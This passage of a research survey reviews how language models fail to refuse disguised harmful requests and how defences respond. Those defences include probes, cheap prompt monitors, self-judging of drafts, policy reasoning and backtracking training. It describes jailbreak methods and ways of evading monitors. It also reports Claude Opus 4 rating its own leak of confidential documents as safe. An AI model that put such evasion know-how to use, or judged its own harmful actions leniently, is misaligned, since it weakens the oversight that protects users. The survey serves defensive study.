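| Disguise | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Harm signal in the answer | Explanation that fits best |
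|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona for the model to play | Kept | Suppressed | Strong | Unused recognition |
| Request reworded by another model | Suppressed | Present | Strong | Missing recognition |
| Request disguised as computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate | Missing recognition |

The reworded requests succeeded despite a refusal signal in the prompt, so that signal is evidently not enough to produce a refusal.

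A check during writing needs the harm signal to return during the answer. But Chua and colleagues took each reading at the token where the signal peaked for that type of attack, so their results show that it returns at some point, but not how late. For requests disguised as code, the signal may hardly return, since a later analysis in the same paper still grouped those answers with harmless ones.

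Chua and colleagues then trained the models so that the harmfulness and refusal signals would rise together. This should help only where there is some harm signal. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate fell from 47% to 6% for reworded requests, but only from 35% to 29% for requests disguised as code. These results fit the account, but the link between the signals may not have caused the improvement, because ordinary refusal training on the same data lowered the rate for reworded requests even further, to 4.7%.

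Other work supports the first and last rows of the table. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same format, then compares the pair with and without a roleplay framing. *SpecCloak* (2026), a later paper on harmful code, summarises that paper's finding as a weaker transfer from recognising harm to refusing. At the other extreme, *Trojan-Speak* (2026) reports that probes did no better than chance on encoded text that a model could not decode, but were almost perfect once the model had learned to decode it.

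### When a probe reads the wording

All of these readings depend on the probe or direction actually measuring harmfulness, and in *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt that it does. Their probes separated harmful from harmless requests with over 98% accuracy on requests from the same collections as the training data, but often failed on new collections. One probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.5% on familiar data but recognised only 29% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set.

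Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful part of each request with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes on Llama-3.1-8B correctly classified only 9% to 25% of these requests as harmless. When the researchers also paraphrased the harmless requests, accuracy recovered almost completely. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, which suggests that the probes had learned typical phrasing and alarming words.

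This weakens the evidence for both explanations. A disguise changes the wording, so a probe that had learned only the plain wording may give a low score even if the model recognised the harm. A persona usually leaves the harmful request in plain words, so a probe that had learned only alarming words would still give a high score, and it would look as if the model had recognised the harm but not acted on it. This criticism applies less to the steering test by Zhao and colleagues because that test measures a change in the model's judgement.

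The choice of probe may also explain why two studies disagree about reworded requests. Chua and colleagues found that rewording suppressed the harm signal. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports that a linear classifier detected requests reworded by the same method, although it missed some other harmful requests. The classifier used the prompt states of diffusion language models, which fill in the positions of an answer over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The models differ, but a trained classifier can also pick up information that lies outside a single direction obtained by subtracting averages. Rewording may therefore have moved the harm information out of that direction without removing it.

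### Predicting that a jailbreak will work

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested whether a prompt's hidden states can predict if an attack will succeed. They applied 35 types of attack to 300 harmful requests, collected 10,800 attempts on each of five open-weight models, and used an automatic grader to label the answers. Their probes used the hidden states at the prompt's last token, averaged across the model's layers. On balanced test data, where guessing gives 50%, accuracy was over 80% for two Llama models and Ministral-8B, and at least 70% for Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-7B.

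These probes do not show that the models recognised what the user was asking. Every request in the collection is harmful, so a perfect detector of harm would classify them all the same way and could not separate successful attacks from failed ones. A probe can predict success without any information about the subject of the request, for example by identifying the type of attack. On Ministral-8B, the median type succeeded in 26% of attempts and the best in over 90%, so knowing the type would make predictions much more accurate. A correct prediction of success also does not reveal whether the model failed to recognise the request or recognised it but did not use that information, because it complies either way.

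The probes' failures on new attacks fit this reading. When Kirch and colleagues trained probes without one type of attack and then tested them on it, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Ministral-8B, which had no explicit safety training, was the exception.

Kirch and colleagues compared linear probes with small neural networks, which can detect combinations of values that no weighted sum can. The networks were only modestly more accurate, though they worked better on layers they had not trained on. The larger difference appeared when the researchers used the probes to change the models' behaviour. With a linear probe, they shifted each hidden state $h$ by the same amount,

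$$h' = h \pm \alpha w,$$

where $w$ is the probe's list of weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With a network, they calculated which small change to each hidden state would most affect the prediction, applied it, and repeated the process, so the shift depended on the hidden state. On 100 plainly worded harmful requests, the shifts guided by the simplest network changed compliance more than the linear ones did, in both directions. Used defensively, they reduced harmful answers more than a short round of safety training on the same data. Kirch and colleagues conclude that the relevant features are non-linear.

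These interventions are evidence that the probes detect something that affects compliance. But they changed the hidden states of the answer as well as the prompt, so they don't show that the prompt's hidden state had determined the outcome before the first word.

Ball and colleagues had found more in common between attacks. For each type of jailbreak, they computed the average change it made to the hidden state, then subtracted that change from the hidden states during other attacks that had succeeded. On average, no more than 14% of the attacks still worked, compared with 57% to 71% after subtracting a random vector of the same size. This need not contradict Kirch and colleagues, because different attacks may share a component that promotes compliance, while the details that decide whether an attempt works vary by type.

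### Restoring refusal with a few changes

Kumar and Ahuja looked for a separate explanation of each jailbreak. Their method, LOCA, starts with a harmful request that the model refuses and a disguised version that it answers. It matches the tokens of the two prompts, then copies small parts of the refused prompt's hidden state into the disguised prompt's hidden state. Each change affects one feature at one token. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into many parts and is related to the transcoder used on Haiku.

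To choose a change, LOCA measures the gap between the first-word probabilities for the two prompts, and estimates the effect of each candidate as

$$\left(g_i \cdot v\right)\left((h_i^{\text{refused}} - h_i^{\text{disguised}}) \cdot v\right),$$

where $v$ is the feature's direction and $g_i$ is the rate at which the gap changes with the hidden state at token $i$. The second factor is the distance the hidden state would move along $v$. LOCA makes the change that should reduce the gap most, recalculates, and repeats.

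LOCA restored refusal on Llama-3.1-8B with an average of six to eight changes in the early layers. Gemma-3-27B needed about nine, and only changes from its middle layers onwards worked reliably. Two earlier methods, adapted to the same task, often failed after 20 changes. Because LOCA copies from a prompt that the model refuses, enough copying should be expected to restore refusal. But the small number of changes needed suggests that a successful disguise can depend on a few details of the hidden state.

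One prompt told Llama that it was operating in a special developer mode. Kumar and Ahuja restored refusal with two changes in a middle layer. They strengthened a feature for harmful requests at a formatting token before the answer and weakened a feature for harmless coding questions at a punctuation mark. They infer that the attack had suppressed a signal of harm and made the request look like ordinary programming. However, the harm feature was weak at a position where Zhao and colleagues found a signal of refusal, so the model may still have recognised the harm elsewhere in the prompt. When Kumar and Ahuja repeated the analysis in an earlier layer, the last of five changes strengthened a feature that seemed to represent harmless questions, which they could not explain. They also judged refusal mainly by the first token, so the counts do not guarantee a complete refusal.

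### Cheap monitors that read only the prompt

A developer can use prompt probes without resolving this dispute, as long as the probes catch enough harmful requests. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested whether Anthropic could replace a separate classifier with one that reuses the guarded model's computation. Running Claude 3.5 Haiku as a separate filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of computation.

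The researchers trained their monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. They compared four designs:

- A mean probe averages the hidden states over the whole prompt. Three harmful tokens in a prompt of 1,000 make up only 0.3% of the average, so long prompts can drown the signal.
- A moving-average probe scores every token and keeps a running average, $m_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,m_{t-1}$, where $s_t$ is the score at token $t$. It takes the highest value of $m_t$ as the result. Three consecutive scores of 0.9 after a run of zeros raise $m_t$ to 0.79, however long the prompt is.
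- A suffix probe adds a question about whether the conversation contains harmful biological information, and reads the hidden state at the end of the question.
- A retrained layer uses a copy of the model's last layer, trained to complete the same question with a verdict, and leaves the guarded model unchanged.

The test set included about 4,000 disguised harmful prompts and 2,500 that had produced harmful answers when outsiders attacked Anthropic's earlier classifiers. The researchers compared detection at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. The table labels each dedicated classifier with the computation it uses, as a share of the guarded model's.

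| Monitor | Extra computation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Worse than the 0.6% classifier |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About equal to the 25% classifier |

Most of the costs for the reused designs are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential.

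The suffix probe's question includes a warning that harmful content may be hidden in fiction or code words. Its success therefore shows that the model can recognise some disguised requests when asked to look for them, but not that it does so while preparing an answer. The moving-average probe performs similarly without adding anything to the prompt, which is better evidence that the model recognises these requests unaided. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) found that adding a classification question consistently improved probes, even when the question named no real criterion. Naming the real categories helped further on some models when false alarms had to be rare.

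Cunningham and colleagues also used the cheap monitors as a first stage, with a full-size classifier examining only the prompts they flagged. If the stages cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ and the first passes on a fraction $f$ of harmless prompts, the average cost is

$$c_1 + f c_2.$$

If a moving-average probe uses 0.1% of the guarded model's computation, the second classifier uses as much as the guarded model itself, and $f = 5\%$, the total is 5.1% of the guarded model's computation. In the tests, two-stage designs cut computation more than tenfold with little loss of detection. But an attacker who gets past the first stage never faces the second. Nobody in the study attacked these monitors directly, and the outsiders' prompts had been aimed at different models and classifiers, so the results may overstate how well the probes would withstand deliberate evasion.

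Google has since put probes into its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tested them on requests related to cyberattacks, including deliberate attempts at evasion, and found that existing designs performed poorly when prompts changed from short to long. New designs worked on long prompts but also needed varied training data to work across other kinds of input. Pairing the probes with a language model prompted to act as a classifier gave the best accuracy for little computation.

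## Asking the model to judge its own draft

One of the prompt monitors that Cunningham and colleagues tested added a question about harmful content to the conversation and read the model's hidden state at the end. A developer can also wait until the model has finished its answer, ask it whether the answer is harmful, and read its reply. By then, the answer may have made explicit what was disguised in the request.

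### One question about a finished answer

The simplest version of this check is *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023), which gives each finished answer to a language model, asks whether the text is harmful, and tells the model to reply with one fixed sentence for yes or another for no. The judge can be a second copy of the model that wrote the answer. It needs no extra training, and it reads the answer without the request.

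Phute and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. They obtained 50 harmful answers from each model by altering requests from AdvBench, a standard set, and added 50 harmless answers. Each model then judged whether its own answers and the other model's were harmful, with the question placed either before or after the text.

| Judge | Writer | Accuracy, question first | Accuracy, question last | False alarms, question first | False alarms, question last |
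|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 98% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 77% | 94.6% | 42% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 81.8% | 80% | 38% |

Both models caught at least 96% of the harmful answers in either order, so the differences in accuracy come almost entirely from false alarms. When the question came first, Llama 2 flagged over 40% of its own harmless answers, including replies to ordinary requests, such as how to open a spreadsheet.

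Phute and colleagues think that Llama 2 becomes overcautious when the question about harm comes before the answer it is judging. This is plausible because the model processes text in order. A question placed first can affect how the model processes every word of the answer, whereas with the question last, the model processes the answer as ordinary text and checks it for harm afterwards.

Phute and colleagues conclude that the method reduces the attack success rate to virtually zero, but their test was small and fairly easy. They hand-picked explicitly harmful answers from Llama 2 and could not get a well-known automated attack to work. Even in the better order, Llama 2's false-alarm rate would be too high for a service whose traffic is mostly harmless. *Any-Depth Alignment* later retested the method on answers that began with long harmful prefills.

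### When a draft is easier to judge than a request

A jailbreak is written to influence the model that answers it, for example by assigning a role, demanding a compliant opening or hiding a word in a puzzle. A judge that reads only the answer does not see these instructions. It also has no half-written sentence to finish, so it avoids the pressure that kept Claude 3.5 Haiku listing ingredients until the full stop. Haiku's answer to the acrostic jailbreak would have been easy to judge, because it began with the decoded word.

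The judge loses much of this advantage if it also reads the disguised request. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) used the guard model Llama Guard 3 both to grade answers and as one of the defences they compared. As the grader, it read each answer alongside the plain harmful request, but as a defence it read the disguised request instead, because a real service never receives the plain version. On one set of disguised requests, the grader marked 65% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers as harmful. With the defence in place, harmful answers still got through for 54% of the requests, so the classifier had stopped only about one in six of the answers it marked as harmful when it could read the plain request.

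If the model judges its draft without seeing the request, it can miss harm that depends on what the user wanted. When a request is disguised, the draft helps only if the model drops the disguise as it writes. Cao and colleagues describe a prompt that replaced a weapon with an old container in a survival story. The model's planned answer kept to the story and never mentioned a weapon, and the model judged it safe. Cao and colleagues think a person might have done the same.

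### Revising the draft in rounds

When a judge can only block a draft, the user gets no answer. In self-refinement, the model instead criticises its draft and rewrites it, and repeats this if the new version is still harmful. Kim, Yuk and Cho (2024) tested the method in *Break the Breakout* with 619 jailbreak prompts on Starling-7B and Zephyr-7B, two open models with little safety training. One round of revision cut the attack success rate from 74% to 2% on Starling and from 80% to 5% on Zephyr.

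A separate scoring model, rather than the models themselves, decided which answers to revise. Kim, Yuk and Cho used the same scoring model to measure the attack success rate, so if it misclassified a harmful answer as safe, the answer was not revised and also counted as a successful defence. The true attack success rates may therefore be higher. The researchers also had to start each critique by saying that the answer had a problem. Otherwise, a model might decide that its answer suited the request and overlook the harm.

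Most of the improvement came within four rounds of critique and revision, and the attack success rate never reached zero. Failed revisions usually had a correct critique but a faulty rewrite, because the jailbreak was still in the conversation and the model followed it again. Kim, Yuk and Cho reduced this problem by putting the original request and answer into JSON, so that the model would treat them as material to edit. They took the idea from attackers, who use such formats to draw a model's attention away from a harmful request. With JSON, one round reduced the attack success rate to 0.5% on Starling and 1.8% on Zephyr.

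In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied why repeated revision settles. They gave models a general instruction, such as to avoid stereotypes, and repeated it for up to ten rounds. A Zephyr model took about six rounds to settle when the task was to produce less toxic text, but only one on multiple-choice questions about social bias. Results on their jailbreak test also settled after one round, but that test reused the procedure from *LLM Self Defense*, where the model only classifies an answer, so it provides little evidence about rewriting.

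Their explanation is that the instruction activates a moral concept inside the model, which makes the model less uncertain about what to write. If $x_t$ is the conversation at round $t$ and $y_t$ is the answer, then

$$P(y_t \mid x_t) = \sum_{c} P(y_t \mid c, x_t)\, P(c \mid x_t),$$

where $c$ is either a moral or an immoral concept. As the probability of the moral concept rises, the model draws more of its answers from the group that fits that concept, and the answers vary less from round to round.

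Liu and colleagues measured the concept by comparing the model's hidden states with the weights of a linear probe for toxicity. Changes in this measure between two rounds predicted with 83% accuracy whether the model's uncertainty rose or fell. This supports a link between the concept and uncertainty but doesn't show that one causes the other. Settling on an answer also doesn't guarantee that it is safe, because a model can consistently give a bad one.

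Liu and colleagues also inserted an immoral instruction at rounds 2, 5 and 8. Each time, the measured concept immediately became much more toxic, despite the moral instructions in earlier rounds. The improvement evidently depends on the instructions still acting on the model, which fits the failures that Kim, Yuk and Cho found when the jailbreak remained in the model's context. Liu and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that moral self-correction is superficial.

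### A draft that the user never sees

If a service streams the first draft, the user can see it before the model has judged or revised it. Reasoning models can avoid this problem. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes a model that can write a long chain of thought, in which it works through a request in ordinary language, before it replies. A service can hide this text, so a harmful draft written there need not reach the user.

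Cao and colleagues trained models to use the hidden text for a method they call Answer-Then-Check:

1. The model summarises, in one to five sentences, the answer it would give, even if the request is harmful.
2. It compares the summary with safety policies and decides whether the planned answer would break one.
3. It writes the visible reply, which is either a full answer or a refusal.

The training set has 80,426 examples. About 35,000 contain harmful requests and 45,000 contain harmless ones. Most requests in each group are written in the style of a jailbreak. The harmless jailbreak-style requests should teach the model not to refuse merely because a prompt looks strange.

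Cao and colleagues used a model without refusal training to draft answers to the harmful requests, because most chat models would refuse. A second model shortened the drafts, and a third, given the relevant policy, wrote the safety analysis. The researchers then removed examples whose analysis contradicted its conclusion.

The following results are for Llama-3.1-8B. The attack success rates, as graded by Llama Guard, are averages over 313 harmful requests in their plain form and under seven kinds of disguise. The over-refusal rates are averages over three sets of harmless requests.

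| Defence | Attack success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 49.9% | 6.7% |
| Llama Guard checks the finished answer | 21.9% | 7.5% |
| Safety training on 262,000 examples, with no draft | 28.3% | 7.7% |
| STAIR, which trains another form of safety reasoning | 18.0% | 23.0% |
| Answer-Then-Check | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| Answer-Then-Check with reinforcement learning | 0.7% | 3.2% |

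Answer-Then-Check performed worse than its average against an attacking model that kept rewording its requests in response to the defended model's replies. Without reinforcement learning, 30% of these attacks still succeeded. The training also lowered the average score on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge from 61.9% to 59.8% without reinforcement learning, and to 57.6% with it.

Drafting accounts for only part of the gain in safety. Qwen2.5-7B had an average attack success rate of 35% after training without drafts, and 25% after Answer-Then-Check training on 63,000 examples from a similar source. Adding examples of three more kinds of attack lowered the rate to 10%. Against an attack that mutates prompt templates, the model trained on the 63,000 examples did much worse than the one trained without drafts. Its attack success rate was 25%, compared with under 1%, as measured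 by a different grader.

A model that judges its own draft has an advantage over a separate filter because it can change the reply instead of just blocking it. Cao and colleagues included 524 examples about self-harm, where a bare refusal can itself do damage. Two other models, used as judges, rated the trained models' replies better than those of the Llama Guard system in 70% to 83% of comparisons.

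Drafting takes time, so the method increased the time Qwen2.5-7B needed for a set of maths problems from 58 to 77 seconds, and its average output grew from 550 to 911 tokens. If all 361 extra tokens are hidden and the model writes 80 tokens a second, someone using a streaming service waits about 4.5 seconds longer for the first visible word. On harmful requests, the method cut the total time from 177 to 46 seconds, because a refusal is much shorter than a full harmful answer.

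Cao and colleagues also trained an adaptive version that skips the draft for ordinary questions. It took 62 seconds on the maths problems. But the model must decide from the prompt whether to draft and check an answer first, and disguising a harmful request can interfere with that decision. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate for one set of reworded requests rose from 10% to 14%.

### Reasoning from the text of the policy

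OpenAI also uses hidden reasoning for safety, but trains the model mainly to reason about the request and the rules that apply to it. Its paper *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that models fail partly because they have to respond instantly, and partly because they have to infer the rules from examples without reading them.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It gives the model safety-related prompts and the relevant policy text, then collects the reasoning and replies. A second model, also given the policies, filters out poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the policy text from the prompts and trains the first model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the second model scores the replies. People do not have to write any of the example answers.

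In OpenAI's published example, a user asks o1 for help avoiding the police, encoding the request with a simple letter-substitution cipher and telling the model not to print the decoded message. o1 decodes the message in its reasoning, recognises what the user wants, considers the policy and refuses. As with Haiku's acrostic, the subject becomes clear only once the model has written it out. But o1 writes it in its hidden reasoning, so it can recognise the problem late without any harmful text reaching the user.

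OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the safety training, because the models differ in many other ways.

Cao and colleagues built their own version of deliberative alignment, which allows a closer comparison. Averaged over two kinds of disguise, attacks succeeded 10.0% of the time against this version, 6.7% against Answer-Then-Check and about 50% against the undefended Llama model. Over-refusal was nearly the same, at 7.6% for deliberative alignment and 7.1% for Answer-Then-Check. Most of the protection in this test came with reasoning about policy, and writing a draft first added a little more. OpenAI's own training might have done better than this version.

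### When the writer and the judge share a weakness

A model that writes something harmful because it doesn't recognise the harm may also miss it when judging its own draft. Phute and colleagues' results offer weak evidence of this. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 each missed one or two of their own 50 harmful answers, depending on where the question was placed, and none of the other's. But using a different model as the judge was not always better overall, since Llama 2 raised far more false alarms on GPT-3.5's answers than on its own.

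A model may also know that a statement is wrong and still let it stand in its own answer. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's answer, as a prefill. Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{P_{\text{own}}}{P_{\text{user}}},$$

where each $P$ is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the correct answer. A model that recovers from 80% of the mistakes in a user's message but only 28.4% of those in its own answer has a blind spot of 64.5%. That was the average for 14 open models without reasoning training.

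Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were often able to correct the mistake but did not start to do so. "However", which Haiku used to begin its late refusal, also helped, though less. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, because the example answers used to train ordinary chat models almost never contain a correction. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that earlier methods for improving self-correction do not formally explain why an error becomes harder for a model to detect once the model has written it.

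Tsui tested models on errors in mathematics, logic and facts, so the results may not hold for harmful answers. The planted mistakes also make the problem look easier to fix than it is. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made themselves and presented them in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have missed some of the others because they lacked the relevant knowledge, which a second copy of the same model would also lack.

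In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in judgements of safety. They asked ten models to rate actions such as code changes and emails. In one condition, a user presented the action in a fresh conversation. In others, the model rated an action it had apparently just taken. The models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own turn.

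On one coding task, a model rating solutions in a fresh conversation scored a randomly chosen correct solution above an incorrect one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated code from its previous turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in the same turn. In an email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 after leaking them itself. Simply telling a model that it had produced the action had little effect, and longer reasoning did not reliably remove the bias.

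These results support the arrangement in *LLM Self Defense*, where a new copy of the model receives the answer as text from a user. They also suggest testing a judge on answers it has just written. Khullar and colleagues found less bias, or none, when models rated text from other sources, so a test on a fixed collection of harmful answers could make a self-check look better than it would be in use.

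Answer-Then-Check puts the draft and the verdict in the same turn, the arrangement that did worst on the coding task. Cao and colleagues found that their Llama model never wrote a harmful draft and then judged it safe when given plain requests, but it did so for 8% of requests in the set that had easily got past Llama Guard. The overall attack success rate on that set was 10%, so mistaken verdicts could account for most of the successful attacks.

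Cao and colleagues attribute the failures to the difficulty of these requests, because the same requests also got past other defences. A comparison with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a separate safety model, supports this to some extent. When that model checked the undefended model's answers, 29% of attacks from the same set succeeded, compared with 10% for Answer-Then-Check. Using a different model as judge did not make up for the lack of safety training. But the comparison doesn't show how well the trained model would have judged its draft in a fresh conversation, which matters because of the bias Khullar and colleagues found.

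*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studies a related weakness in models trained with deliberative alignment and attributes their unsafe behaviour to the base model. If that is right, a model's safety reasoning can inherit faults from the base model it was trained from.

### Whether the reply follows the written check

A correct verdict protects the user only if the model acts on it. Two recent training methods grade whether the reply is consistent with the reasoning. In *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), the grader looks for answers that ignore a danger the reasoning identified, and for answers that suddenly address a danger the reasoning missed. The grading rules in *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) require the reasoning to support everything important in the answer, including its stance on safety. These graders can detect contradictions between the written reasoning and the answer,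 but not whether that reasoning caused the answer.

How a developer trains the model to write drafts also affects what a reader can learn from them. In the reinforcement-learning version of Answer-Then-Check, Cao and colleagues rewarded the model for safe drafts as well as safe replies, partly so that a service could show the reasoning to users. The drafts' average safety score rose from 0.79 to 0.995 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the method originally relied on the draft to expose what a disguised request would produce, and this reward teaches the model to keep harmful content out of the draft.

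Google reported in October 2026 that a training penalty accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning made the model openly discuss shortcuts less often, but the result did not show that it took fewer of them. If training has rewarded clean drafts, a clean draft is weak evidence that the reply is safe, and developers still have to check the reply itself. When a classifier that was not used in the reward checked the replies from the reinforcement-learning version, it marked only 0.4% of them as harmful.

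## Training a model to stop mid-answer and start again

Hidden drafts keep harmful text from the user but make the user wait. A developer can instead let the model write its answer directly and train it to stop when the answer turns harmful. Ordinary refusal training does not reliably teach this, as Kim and colleagues found when they tested a Llama model on unfinished sentences.

### Why refusals cluster at the start

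Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, traced this weakness to what they call shallow safety alignment. They compared two chat models with their base models, the versions that had not yet gone through safety training. Using a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, they produced harmful answers to the 330 requests in HEx-PHI, a standard test set. At each token $k$ of these answers, they measured how far the chat model's predictions differed from the base model's:

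$$D_k = \sum_w P_{\text{chat}}(w \mid x, y_{<k}) \log \frac{P_{\text{chat}}(w \mid x, y_{<k})}{P_{\text{base}}(w \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer up to that point, and the sum runs over every token $w$ in the vocabulary. This quantity, called the KL divergence, is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every token. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B it was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

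The first few tokens of an answer can make a model without safety training look safe. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answers were prefilled with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the same prefill cut the figure from 85.4% to 1.0%. Safety training can therefore produce good safety scores just by making such openings likely.

Qi and colleagues think that the usual training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers of its own, has a similar gap. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so training has little chance to penalise what would follow one. If $h$ is a harmful answer and $h_1$ its first token, then

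$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\, P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Training can push the probability of a complete harmful answer close to zero just by making the model unlikely to start one, while leaving it almost certain to continue once it has started. A prefill, or a disguise that gets the model past its first few words, removes that protection.

### Recovery examples

To reduce the second factor as well, Qi and colleagues wrote training examples that begin with a harmful answer and switch to a refusal, often in the middle of a sentence. Each example combines a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. Training raises

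$$\log P(r \mid x, h_{\le k}),$$

where $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. In half of the cases $k=0$, which is ordinary refusal training, and in the other half $k$ is a random number from 1 to 100. The researchers used only 256 such examples on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They mixed in harmless requests paired with the model's own earlier answers, so that it would keep answering those as before.

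| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Computer-optimised suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The improvement is largest on prefills, which the training examples closely resemble. It is smaller against the GCG suffix attack, in which a program searches for a string of characters that makes a compliant opening likely. The suffix stays in the prompt and may keep influencing the model after the opening. The training had little effect on general ability, although the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

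Qi and colleagues found that the KL divergence rose at later tokens, but this does not show whether the change was towards safety. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead measures how much training suppresses the tokens of an unsafe answer. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard preference training and 9.0 with training in stages. The models trained in stages also resisted prefills better.

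Fine-tuning on harmful data still breaks the deeper safety alignment that Qi and colleagues gave their model. Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers, says in Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deep safety alignment is necessary but not sufficient. Even when a model recovers partway through an answer, the harmful opening remains in the text.

### Discarding the whole answer

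Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained a model to write a special reset token when its answer becomes unsafe, then write a new answer from scratch. The model can still read its first attempt while it writes the new answer, which may help it see what to avoid. When it has finished, the software deletes everything up to and including the reset token.

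The training has two stages:

1. The model learns to imitate examples of resetting. The researchers took unsafe answers that safety training normally throws away, and cut them at random points until the guard model Llama Guard 2 judged the fragment unsafe. They then trained the model to follow this fragment with the reset token and a safe answer. They did not train it to write the fragment.
2. The model learns when to reset, through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes one answer in a pair more likely relative to the other. One kind of pair favours resetting an unsafe answer over finishing it. The other favours finishing a safe answer over resetting it and writing an unsafe one.

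Zhang and colleagues trained base versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B this way, and trained comparison models on the same data without resets. They tested all the models on 1,033 harmful prompts.

| Model | Training | Unsafe answers | Answers with a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Both stages, no resets | 5.2% | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Resets, first stage only | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | Resets, both stages | 1.5% | 49.9% |
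| Gemma-2-2B | Both stages, no resets | 10.8% | None |
| Gemma-2-2B | Resets, first stage only | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Resets, both stages | 6.1% | 60.6% |

Training by imitation alone hardly helped because the models almost never used the reset token. After the second stage, they used it far more than necessary. The Llama comparison model gave unsafe answers to about one prompt in twenty, but the reset model started again on half of the prompts. In one published example, the model declines to write a tutorial on fake news, resets, and declines again. The training had included no pairs that discourage replacing one safe answer with another. Llama Guard 2 selected the training fragments and also graded the final answers, so harm that it tends to miss would not show up in these figures.

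On the harmful prompts, resetting made users wait about a second longer for the first token they could keep, and the system produced 12% fewer useful tokens per second. An operator can reduce this slowdown with a logit bias, a fixed amount subtracted from the reset token's score before the software picks the next token. A small bias removed most of the slowdown and kept nearly all of the safety gain. The models rarely reset on ordinary requests.

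Resets worked best against prefills, where the attack success rate on Llama fell from 85.0% to 2.6%. They worked less well against AutoDAN, an automated attack that writes long prompts in the style of hand-made jailbreaks. AutoDAN still succeeded in 37% of attempts on Llama and 60% on Gemma, and Gemma reset in only 23.5% of these attempts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the prompts were too unlike the training data. Unfamiliar prompts can apparently make it harder for a model to recognise a harmful answer even after it has begun to write one, which is a bad sign for catching disguised requests.

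Another attack targeted the reset token itself by searching for a suffix that produces a harmful answer while keeping the token unlikely at every position. It succeeded in 21% of attempts on Llama, close to the 16.5% for the ordinary suffix attack. The token is hard to suppress because the model can write it after any word. Repeated sampling also made an unsafe answer more likely. With ten random samples per prompt, the Llama reset model gave at least one unsafe answer to 16% of the prompts, and the comparison model to 66%.

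### Deleting only the faulty passage

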